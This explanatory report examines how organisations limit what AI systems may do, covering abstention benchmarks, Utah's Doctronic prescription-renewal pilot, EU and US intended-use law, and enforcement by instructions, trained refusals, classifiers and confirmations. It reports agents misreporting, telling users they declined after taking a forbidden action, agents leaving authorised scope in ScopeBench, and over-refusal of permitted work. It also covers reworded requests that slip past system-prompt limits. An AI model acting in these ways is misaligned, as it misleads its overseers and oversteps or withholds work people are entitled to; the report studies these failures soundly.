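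| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Fable 5.1. This is partly because a model that can't answer an obscure question also can't detect that the right answer is missing, and it may already have abstained when that answer was included.

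When the right answer was among the options, Astra answered 37% of the questions, and the published figures imply that about nine in ten of those answers were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol answered nearly everything and got fewer than six in ten right. Astra's caution therefore kept its error rate low, as a good threshold would. But when the right answer was missing, Astra still picked an option, necessarily a wrong one, 26% of the time. Language models wrote and checked the questions without expert review, so some may be faulty.

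When a model fails to abstain, users cannot rely on the answer's tone to warn them that it may be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.56, where chance is 0.5). When a question didn't specify what it was referring to, the models that answered stated their assumption, or first pointed out the missing information, in 5.7% of cases.

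### Agents that stop too late

An agent that uses tools can do damage before it declines. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds the next flight full, admitting that it can't finish the task doesn't restore the original seat.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AgentAbstain* with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair were identical except for one change, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or contradictory records, that made the second unsafe or impossible to complete properly. An agent passed only if it did the first task and declined the second, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

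Liu and colleagues tested 17 models available in spring 2026. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and abstained correctly on 59.1% of those they should have declined. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at abstaining than at acting. Models that were good at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining, so an organisation cannot infer one skill from the other.

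The agents were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending money, than with tasks that only asked for a report. When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received it in a tool's output. In 2.6% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took the forbidden action and then told the user that it had declined. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate was roughly one in ten such runs on tasks that involved changes.

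An agent's report that it declined is therefore weak evidence that it did nothing, and the organisation has to check its action log. Liu and colleagues discuss a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian to put a checkpoint before each tool call. If a detail, a verification or the authority to act is missing, the checkpoint blocks the call and routes the task to a clarifying question, a further check or a handoff. With this checkpoint, the flight agent could not cancel anything until it had confirmed a seat on the later flight.

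### Tests that reward guessing

Developers could presumably train models to decline more often, but many models still answer readily. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is because most of the tests on which developers compete give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer.

Suppose two models know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first declines those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 more right and scores 70, so it ranks higher despite giving 30 wrong answers.

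Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave that answer partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer with some made-up details. Giving a model a search engine does not change the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

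They propose that each test should state a confidence target *t* in its instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a model with a chance *q* of being right, the expected score for answering is then

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *t*. With a target of 50% the penalty is 1 point, and with a target of 90% it is 9. In the example, a penalty of 1 reduces the guessing model's score to 40, while the cautious model keeps its 60. Stating the target matters because a model cannot otherwise tell how cautious to be. This is Chow's rule applied to examinations, and it matches the training reward in the previous section except for scale.

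Some scoring has since changed. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from autumn 2026, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalise declining. Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and would have come first on a test that counted only right answers, but its net score was 46 because it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It declined, or only partly answered, about 10%.

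The same benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Fable 5.1's rate works out at roughly 69%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model can easily lower its rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In an earlier round, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knew few of the answers.

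Developers now publish such rates too, but the figures can change after publication. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, changed it to 2% within hours and later changed it again. The company said the corrected numbers were its best estimate of the performance users would get.

A penalty of 1 point is also far too small for many jobs, because it is right only when a referral costs half as much as an error. The billing company, with its $2 referrals and $50 errors, should have the assistant answer only when it is at least 96% sure, which corresponds to a penalty of 24. At that penalty, a model that gave 22 wrong answers and 68 right ones in 100 questions would lose 528 points and earn only 68, so a model that declined every question would score higher. An organisation choosing a model should therefore recalculate the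 published results with a penalty based on its own costs, and use the same penalty in its acceptance tests.

The arithmetic behind the incentive argument is convincing, and the argument is consistent with the harm that reasoning training does to abstention. It is less clear how much of the problem better scoring would solve, because penalizing wrong answers encourages a model to abstain when it has doubts but does not prevent confident errors.

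### Abstention alongside category exclusions

Within permitted work, abstention can catch cases that nobody thought to list. The billing assistant's 100 least confident answers contained 30 of its 50 errors. If those questions came from every topic and shared only awkward wording, no category exclusion could have blocked them without also blocking hundreds of easy ones.

When one error could be disastrous, a threshold is a poor substitute for excluding the whole category of work. The office assistant deletes 50 old customer records a month. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $200,000 and a referral costs $2. Under Chow's rule, the assistant should delete a record only if the chance of an error is below 1 in 100,000. Confirming that its most confident deletions meet this standard would take about 300,000 checked deletions without an error, or 500 years of work at the current rate. Forbidding the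 assistant to delete records would cost the office $100 a month in referrals.

The category rule should also run first, in software that ignores the model's confidence. Otherwise a confident model could bypass both controls, and a change in conditions that made the confidence threshold unreliable would also weaken the exclusion.

Some errors get past both category exclusions and abstention. For example, an X-ray model may wrongly but confidently clear an untreated patient. The hospital can't name a category in advance that would exclude this patient, and the model's confidence score is too high to trigger a referral. To find such patients, a radiologist has to read a random sample of the X-rays on which the model was confident.

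## Writing the boundary

An organisation has to put a category exclusion into words before staff or software can apply it. It can list what the AI system may do, list what it may not do, or set a general standard such as "no high-stakes decisions". The choice matters mainly for requests that nobody had in mind when writing the rule.

### Three ways to word an exclusion

A *closed list* names everything the system may do and excludes the rest. If a clinic's assistant may renew only the drugs on a list, it can't renew a new drug until someone adds it. Whoever writes the list therefore decides doubtful cases in advance. Closed lists usually fail through over-refusal, because useful work has to wait for the next revision. An entry can also cover more than the writer intended. Listing "prednisone" permits renewals for a patient who has taken a low dose every day for years, but also for one who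 wants to repeat last winter's one-week course.

A *forbidden list* names what the system may not do and allows everything else. If an office forbids its assistant to trade stocks but doesn't think to list cryptocurrency, the assistant may buy some. The system does doubtful tasks by default, without anyone deciding whether it should, and the office finds out afterwards.

A *general standard* can cover cases that nobody thought to list, but someone has to judge whether it applies to each one. The model or the employee working with it usually makes that judgment at the moment of use, and a reviewer or a court may disagree months later. Two employees may classify the same refund differently, and one who is in a hurry has a reason to decide that the refund isn't high-stakes.

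Suppose a clinic's assistant meets 20 new kinds of request in a year, all equally common, and that 2 of them are dangerous for it to handle. A closed list turns away all 20, including 18 harmless ones. A forbidden list admits all 20. Under a general standard, suppose the model catches 80% of the dangerous requests and wrongly turns away 10% of the harmless ones. If handling a dangerous request does *H* times as much harm as turning away a harmless one, the totals are:

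- closed list: 18;
- forbidden list: 2*H*;
- general standard: 0.4*H* + 1.8.

With these invented figures, the general standard does the least harm when *H* is between about 1.1 and 40. Above 40 the closed list is best, and a wrong renewal of a dangerous drug could easily be that much worse than a delay. If the model catches only half of the dangerous requests, the closed list is best once *H* passes about 16.

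An organisation can also combine the two, using a closed list to exclude whole categories of work and a general standard to catch unusual cases within the permitted categories.

### How Utah limited Doctronic

Utah's prescription trial combines all three. The state and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025, and the state announced the service on 6 January 2026. The contract, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), allows the company's AI to renew only the 192 drugs on a closed list. It also forbids the AI to renew controlled substances, write first prescriptions or change a treatment plan. A general standard requires the AI to send a case to a physician when "clinical complexity exceeds predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient's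 condition suggests a complication from the drug. The contract gives no figures for those thresholds, so Doctronic has considerable freedom in setting them.

Before any medical questions, the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software matches the name on it to the patient's verified identity. If the pharmacy database holds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician. The AI then asks what the drug is for and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists learn that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it back to a Doctronic physician.

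The boundary has legal force because the state's promise not to enforce certain licensing rules holds only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. A renewal outside the list would lose that protection. The promise also covers physicians whose names appear on the AI's renewals but who never deal with the patient.

The contract reduces physicians' involvement in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
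2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the AI has made it.
3. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase differently, reporting that the company would check only 10% of cases, a much weaker safeguard than the contract requires. The contract also lists the measures the company must report in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing score for any of them. The decision to withdraw physicians' review therefore rests on a general standard that is less precise than the list of drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes that standard as "consistent safety".

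### What the drug list contains

The scheme excludes opioids, which are controlled substances, but it doesn't exclude pain drugs in general, although some descriptions suggest that it does. Doctronic's public list, the *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, has 27 drugs under "Pain & Inflammation", including ibuprofen, naproxen, celecoxib and several muscle relaxants. The company also excludes stimulants, the main drugs for ADHD, and no drug on the list has ADHD among its stated uses.

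Other entries fit less well with the company's description of the list as maintenance drugs with the riskier categories removed. Doctronic excludes injectables, yet the entry for medroxyprogesterone names two brands, Provera and Depo-Provera, and the second is an injection. The list also includes ketorolac, a strong painkiller that American labels limit to five days of use, which makes it hard to see as a maintenance drug. Fioricet, a headache remedy, contains the barbiturate butalbital, which is a controlled substance, but federal rules have exempted this combination. Whether Fioricet falls under "controlled substances" therefore depends on whether the reader applies the term to the ingredient or the product.

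These entries show how a list of drug names can permit something that an excluded category was meant to rule out. They do not show that the AI has ever renewed an injection or a long course of ketorolac, and the screening questions or a physician might well stop such a request. More precise entries, such as "medroxyprogesterone, tablets only", would help.

A similar problem arises when a patient takes a listed drug for an unlisted condition. The contract lists one or two conditions for each drug, but its ban mentions only drugs that are not on the list. Spironolactone is listed for heart failure and high blood pressure, but many people take it for acne, and the contract does not specify whether the AI may renew it for them.

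State officials have drawn some of these finer distinctions since the launch. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that the AI should never renew a short, tapering course of a steroid such as prednisone. Prednisone would stay on the list for long-term use, but patients taking it that way would need to see a physician after 60 days and then every quarter.

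The same memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. It then calls for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and for current laboratory values before renewals of three anti-clotting drugs. It also identifies kidney tests as relevant to metformin, another drug on the list. Officials may have meant to exclude only drugs that need very frequent tests, such as warfarin, but "routine laboratory monitoring" doesn't make that clear. The contract should specify which prevails when a description and a list conflict.

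Even the length of the list is uncertain. Doctronic's page gives a total of 190 drugs but lists 191, including flecainide, the heart-rhythm drug that the state proposed to remove. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that one drug has been removed. If that drug was flecainide, the company may have corrected the total but forgotten to delete the entry. The discrepancy matters little if the software uses the right list, but patients and pharmacists can check only the public one.

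### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published the five-month figures mentioned earlier. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget, it escalated the rest for reasons such as complications or a need for new lab work. The physicians judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

The news reports do not give the number of cases that Doctronic's physicians reviewed. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, which covers 250 patients, so the results probably come from fewer than 250 patients. Some patients renewed two or three prescriptions, so there may be more cases than patients. If there were 250 cases, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 86% to 94% for the agreement rate and about 21% to 43% for the share of overcautious escalations.

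Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher figure, that either the first physician or a second one found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer check would also send a random sample of the renewals that the first physician approved to a second reviewer.

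The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not notice what it had failed to find out. For example, a pharmacist can measure a patient's blood pressure before a renewal of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list, but the AI cannot (comment in Drug Topics, 2026). These percentages are also not leak rates, so they do not show whether the AI kept to its permitted scope.

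About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in each case where its AI and a clinician disagreed, and no rating was above "minor-to-moderate". With so few patients, though, a rare but serious error might not have occurred yet.

### A treatment decision inside a renewal

In April 2026 the state's medical board objected to the scheme for reasons that bear on how the boundary is worded. According to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose safely, look for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without these checks may spend months or years on a poor treatment. The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and asked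 the state to suspend it immediately.

The AI may renew a prescription but may not change a treatment plan. If the board is right, the permitted subtask contains a forbidden one, because renewing blood pressure pills at the same dose means deciding that the dose should stay the same. A physician who made that decision badly would have made a treatment error, even though the prescription had not changed.

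The scheme's supporters have described prescription renewal both as administrative work and as medical decision-making. Doctronic calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks" in its proposal, but the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the scheme as the first state-approved one that lets an AI system legally take part in medical decisions. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejects the administrative description because a renewal often requires individual judgement about whether a patient's condition has changed. The American College of Physicians objects to any plan to let an AI system approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

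The state replied to the board the next day and declined to suspend the pilot. It pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to assess effectiveness, side effects and interactions much as a clinician would, and that complex cases went to a physician. These points largely answer the objection for the first phase, but not for the third, when most patients would get a renewal that no physician had seen. The state also effectively accepted the board's description of a renewal, because an administrative task would not need an assessment modelled on clinical decisions.

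Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, which the state criticised as business conducted outside a public meeting. The members present on 21 May then voted unanimously to ratify it and to hold a joint meeting with the AI office, according to the board's minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The two bodies have since formed a working group.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one. According to its slides, it has also strengthened the requirements on health records and clarified the terms on liability. In the same slides, the state asks the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. By August 2026 Doctronic was still in the first phase. The contract's original 12-month term ended in late October, with an option to extend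 it once by up to a year.

### A diagnosis inside a summary

Software that writes notes for doctors raises the same difficulty. Suppose a patient tells a doctor that her chest feels tight when she climbs stairs and that she often has heartburn. The doctor orders tests and names no cause. An AI system that is allowed to summarise consultations but not to diagnose writes "exertional chest pain, probable angina". Its summary now includes a diagnosis. Even without "probable angina", a note that mentions the stairs and leaves out the heartburn would steer the next reader towards a heart problem.

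A narrower rule would allow the summary to name a condition only if someone named it during the consultation. A reviewer can check that against the transcript, whereas people can disagree about what "no diagnosis" covers. A summary could follow the narrower rule and still mislead through its choice of symptoms, so someone also has to compare a sample of the notes with the recordings.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, discussed TORTUS, a product that transcribes consultations and turns them into notes and letters, at a workshop in February 2026. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the views of delegates from industry, medicine, universities and the health service, and is not official policy. TORTUS's maker has declared it a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. If it moved from documenting a consultation to supporting a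 diagnosis, it would probably need a higher class and stronger evidence. The delegates found it hard to say exactly where documenting ends and supporting a diagnosis begins. They also worried that clinicians who found the notes accurate would stop checking them, which would remove the safeguard that makes a low class reasonable.

The other product, Nu, is an AI health coach from Numan, a digital healthcare provider. Numan presents Nu as a wellness tool rather than a medical device, but planned to have it explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the boundary once it interpreted a person's own medical data to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They also felt that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is usually about lifestyle, could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity drugs.

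Delegates also tried to base the boundary on phrasing. They regarded "You have this disease" as medical advice but were more relaxed about "You may have this disease", which leaves the decision to the user. This boundary is weak because a developer can add "may" to every answer without changing what users do next. It also fits poorly with the MHRA's explanation of direct diagnosis, under which an indicative diagnosis may be enough to qualify when the user is a layperson.

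They were firmer about disclaimers, and considered a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient. They thought a product's status should depend on what it does and the risks involved, and wanted manufacturers to build in technical limits against uses beyond the intended purpose. They also cautioned that if a regulated product refuses too much, patients may turn to a general chatbot that has no such limits. The excluded work would then go to another AI system, possibly a worse one.

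Doctronic's terms of service did not match what its product did. Under the terms, its services did not create a doctor–patient relationship, the company was not liable for malpractice, and damages were capped at $200 or six months' fees per claim, whichever was greater. The Utah office wanted the company to delete the malpractice waiver and lift the other two terms for AI renewals, because the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement.

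### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 gives a written boundary legal consequences. Article 3 defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider (usually the developer) specifies in the instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. A provider that prohibits medical use in its instructions but advertises the product to clinics has given conflicting accounts of the product's intended purpose.

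The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and many AI systems in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both the intended purpose and *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If hurried doctors will predictably treat a summary as a diagnosis, the provider of a high-risk summarising tool must plan for that even if its instructions forbid it. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must follow the provider's instructions.

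Under Article 25, a deployer also counts as a system's provider if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Suppose a company buys a general chatbot for drafting letters and its personnel department sets it up to rank job applicants. The company would then need the risk management, documentation and conformity assessment that the Act requires of developers. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information, but it need not hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. A written exclusion can therefore move responsibility to the customer without preventing the use.

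These duties do not apply yet. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

### Intended use in American device law

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. The agency can infer that intent from advertising, what sales staff tell customers, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. An app labelled "for wellness only" may still be a diagnostic device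 if the company advertises it as a way to tell whether a mole is cancerous.

Since 2021 the regulation has also barred the FDA from treating a device authorised for one use as intended for another solely because the company knows that doctors use it that way. The EU Act, by contrast, requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess, from the start, foreseeable uses outside the system's purpose. American manufacturers have other safety duties, so they cannot simply ignore such uses, but the definition of intended use gives them less reason to look for them.

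American law also exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, provided the professionals can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly. A tool can therefore lose the exemption without any change to its code if the company starts offering it to patients.

Doctronic's contract with Utah waives only specified state rules and leaves federal law in force. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. For now, the limits on what Doctronic's chatbot may prescribe depend mainly on the contract, which either side can end at any time.

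## Enforcing the boundary

A contract or label can forbid an AI system from performing a subtask, but enforcing that rule requires a way to stop the system when a user requests the subtask. Methods differ mainly in how much they depend on the user's cooperation. A user can ignore a restriction in the terms of service, or never read it, but can't make a chatbot place an order through a pharmacy connection it doesn't have. The table orders the methods from most to least dependent on that cooperation.

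| Means | What it prevents | Cost to permitted work | How to measure leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of use, disclaimers | Excluded use by people who read the words and obey | Almost none | Count excluded requests that the system fulfils |
| Instructions to the model | Excluded requests that the model recognises | Some over-refusal | Test requests, then samples of real ones |
| Trained refusals | Requests like those in the training | Often heavy over-refusal | Test requests, then samples of real ones |
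| Separate classifier | Some of what the model lets through | False alarms | Review a sample of what it passed |
| Required confirmation | Mistakes that the user notices | An interruption each time | Count risky actions taken without asking |
| Missing tools, blocked sites | Actions that need the tool or site | Harmless uses of the same tool | Compare completed actions with the exclusions |
| Physical or location lock | Use outside the permitted place or conditions | Safe uses outside them | Compare records of use with the limits |

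Confirmation fits this order imperfectly, because software can make a user answer a question but can't make the user read it.

### Terms of use and disclaimers

Terms of use matter mostly after misuse, when a company suspends an account or disputes a claim for damages. OpenAI's policies told Operator users not to automate decisions in high-stakes areas such as stock trading. People often ignore such terms. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that the public increasingly uses general-purpose language models for decisions about health, despite statements that the models should not be used for clinical decisions.

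A disclaimer puts similar words into the answer, where the user is more likely to see them. It can make the user more careful, but it doesn't exclude the subtask, because the model has already done it.

Disclaimers have also become rare. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a qualified professional, but not advice to see a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

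The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and mostly from its answers about mental health, 80.7% of which had a disclaimer. On questions about the safety and interactions of medicines, which are the closest to prescribing, the rate was 0.3%, so it could hardly fall.

For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer for 27% of mammograms, 69% of chest X-rays and 26% of skin photographs, and the other three models from 2025 added almost none, so a simple average over the four would be about 10%.

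The study measured whether disclaimers appeared, not whether they changed what readers did, so it can't show how much protection users lost. It also tested the models through their programming interfaces, so it would have missed a permanent warning on an app's screen. It does show that a safeguard can disappear when a developer releases a new model. A clinic that wants a notice on every answer should have its own software add it.

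### Instructions to the model

An organisation usually writes its boundary into the system prompt, which the user doesn't have to read. The model has to recognise when a user asks for an excluded subtask and decline it despite the user's instructions.

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to stay within the FDA's rules for software that is not a medical device (*Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*). Across a range of clinical scenarios, both readily gave the kind of advice the FDA regulates as a device. The models broke the instruction most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. The published version of the paper, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025), concludes that formal clinical use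 of such models may need regulation.

That pattern may not be wholly bad. A bystander alone with someone who has collapsed has no one else to ask, so good advice from a chatbot would do less harm than a refusal. An exclusion that makes sense in a clinic can therefore fail the total-harm test elsewhere. But a clinic that relied on the instruction would have been wrong about what its system did.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma et al., 2025) measured how often such instructions fail. Each of its 21 assistants had a system prompt that listed its role, its permitted and forbidden requests, and examples of both. Each assistant received permitted questions, plainly unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions reworded to look like part of its job. The table gives the English results for five of the 20 models tested.

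| Model | Permitted questions refused | Unrelated questions answered | Reworded questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 1% | 20% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30% | 96% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 26% | 6% | 82% |
| Mistral (24B) | 27% | 0.1% | 24% |

Qwen, Llama and Gemma had an average leak rate of 12% on the unrelated questions and 83% on the reworded ones. (The paper's summary gives 71% for the reworded questions, which appears to be the difference between the two rates.) Mistral had by far the lowest leak rate on reworded questions, but it also refused more than a quarter of the permitted questions.

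The rewording was deliberate, so these rates probably overstate what ordinary users would cause. The rates for unrelated questions probably understate it. A patient who asks an appointment assistant whether to stop a medicine before a scan isn't trying to trick anyone, but the question comes up during permitted business. The exam questions were also harmless, and a model might be more careful with a request for a dose. The models are more than a year old. Lei and colleagues found that extra prompting helped, and one method, which ties the model's reply back to its stated policy, raised Llama-3.3's result by 41%.

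Agents may also be under pressure to cross a limit when it blocks the goal they were given. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents that look for security weaknesses in computer systems, where an organisation authorises testers to examine only some machines. The agents tried each job first without limits and then, in a separate run, with a stated scope. When they could reach the goal only by leaving that scope, they left it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model. Models of very similar ability differed significantly in how well they kept to the scope, so an organisation has to test for this separately from ability.

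The way *ScopeBench* counted violations is useful for other agents too. An automatic check could detect whether an agent had submitted the "flag", a hidden piece of text that proves it reached the goal. But an agent can leave its scope without reaching the goal, or find the flag and not submit it. *ScopeBench* identified 331 additional violations in runs without a submitted flag. Similarly, an office that counted only completed refunds would miss the times its assistant tried to issue one and ran into an error.

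### Trained refusals

A developer can train the model to refuse certain tasks, so that the boundary does not depend on each customer's prompt. OpenAI did this with Operator, which refused 94% of a set of artificially generated requests for high-risk tasks such as banking transactions.

Operator refused 45% of acceptable requests in OpenAI's standard test for its chat models, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI said it had made the first release especially cautious.

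In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3, and in July it released ChatGPT agent. The next table shows refusal rates on high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, and over-refusal rates from a separate test. The refusal rates come from OpenAI's description of ChatGPT agent, and the over-refusal rates come from OpenAI (2025), its safety report on the o3 version of Operator.

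| System | High-stakes financial tasks refused | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 92% | 30% |
| Operator with o3 | 98% | 13% |
| ChatGPT agent | 89% | no figure given |

The change to o3 improved both columns, so stricter enforcement does not always increase over-refusal. ChatGPT agent, released in July, then let through 11% of the forbidden financial tasks, compared with 2% for the May version. OpenAI did not give the number of test tasks with these rates, so chance may explain part of the gap. A customer that had approved the May version would still have needed to repeat the test in July.

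The over-refusal rates of 45% and 30% for the first Operator come from different sets of requests, and neither predicts how often it would refuse acceptable requests in ordinary use. Developers usually fill such tests with acceptable requests that resemble forbidden ones, so someone ordering groceries would probably see far fewer refusals.

### Why a test result is not a leak rate

The leak rate in deployment depends on what real users ask for, which may be quite different from the test requests. A refusal rate of 94% in testing therefore does not imply a leak rate of 6% in deployment.

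Two sets of results from OpenAI show how much measured performance depends on the requests tested. On its standard test of forbidden content, ChatGPT agent gave an acceptable response at least 98.8% of the time in every category. On a harder set of long conversations modelled on real use, the rates ranged from 98.9% for extremism down to 80.3% for threatening harassment, a failure rate of almost one in five that the standard test didn't reveal. OpenAI designed the second set to be difficult, so it doesn't give a leak rate either.

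Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the excluded requests an agent receives look like the test and that it refuses 94% of those. The other 20% arise halfway through a permitted task, for instance when a request to pay a bill turns out to need a bank transfer, and the agent refuses only 60% of them. The leak rate is then

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 40% = 12.8%,

which is more than twice what the test suggested.

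Test results are also measured per request, while the leak rate is measured per job. A user whose request fails may rephrase it and try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 17% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again, but counting each refusal as a prevented job still makes the boundary look stronger than it is.

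The error can also be an underestimate. Operator's 94% describes the model alone, and a blocked website or a cautious user may stop some of the remaining 6%.

To measure the leak rate, someone has to read records of real use, decide which jobs were excluded, and count how many the system did anyway. A random sample will contain few rare jobs such as bank transfers, so searching for every conversation that mentions a bank and reading those is more efficient. Reading a random sample of the rest gives an estimate of what the search missed. The organisation can also start from the outcome, for example by checking a bank statement, which lists every transfer, including those the agent recorded as something else.

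### Separate classifiers

A *classifier* is a second program that reads the request, the draft answer or the planned action and blocks anything excluded. It doesn't have to complete the task itself, so it is less biased toward helping. The organisation can also update it without retraining the main model. According to OpenAI, Operator had a classifier that examined the current screenshot and paused the work if it detected suspicious activity. That classifier guards against malicious web pages, so its results would be weak evidence of how well a classifier blocks ordinary requests outside the permitted scope.

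False alarms are the main drawback, and they can outnumber correct blocks when excluded work is rare. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are excluded. A classifier that catches 95% of the excluded requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted ones will block 950 excluded requests and 990 permitted ones, so more than half of the requests it blocks should have been allowed.

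A classifier adds the most protection when it misses different requests from the ones the model misses. If the model refuses 94% of 1,000 requests for excluded subtasks, 60 get through. A classifier that catches 95% of those 60 leaves 3. But the requests the model missed are probably hard for the classifier too, and if it catches only half of them, 30 get through. The organisation therefore needs to test the classifier on requests the model let through, because a general test will overstate how many of them it catches.

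### Required confirmation

A confirmation step makes the system ask the user for approval before an action. It is a poor way to enforce an exclusion, because a user who asked for a forbidden bank transfer will approve it. It is useful for catching mistakes in permitted work, such as an email addressed to the wrong person.

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, and Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. The company estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. The two figures come from different measurements, but if both are right, users must catch about 98% of the mistakes they are asked to approve. That rate is optimistic for users who have already approved dozens of correct actions. If they caught only half, the risk reduction would be 46%.

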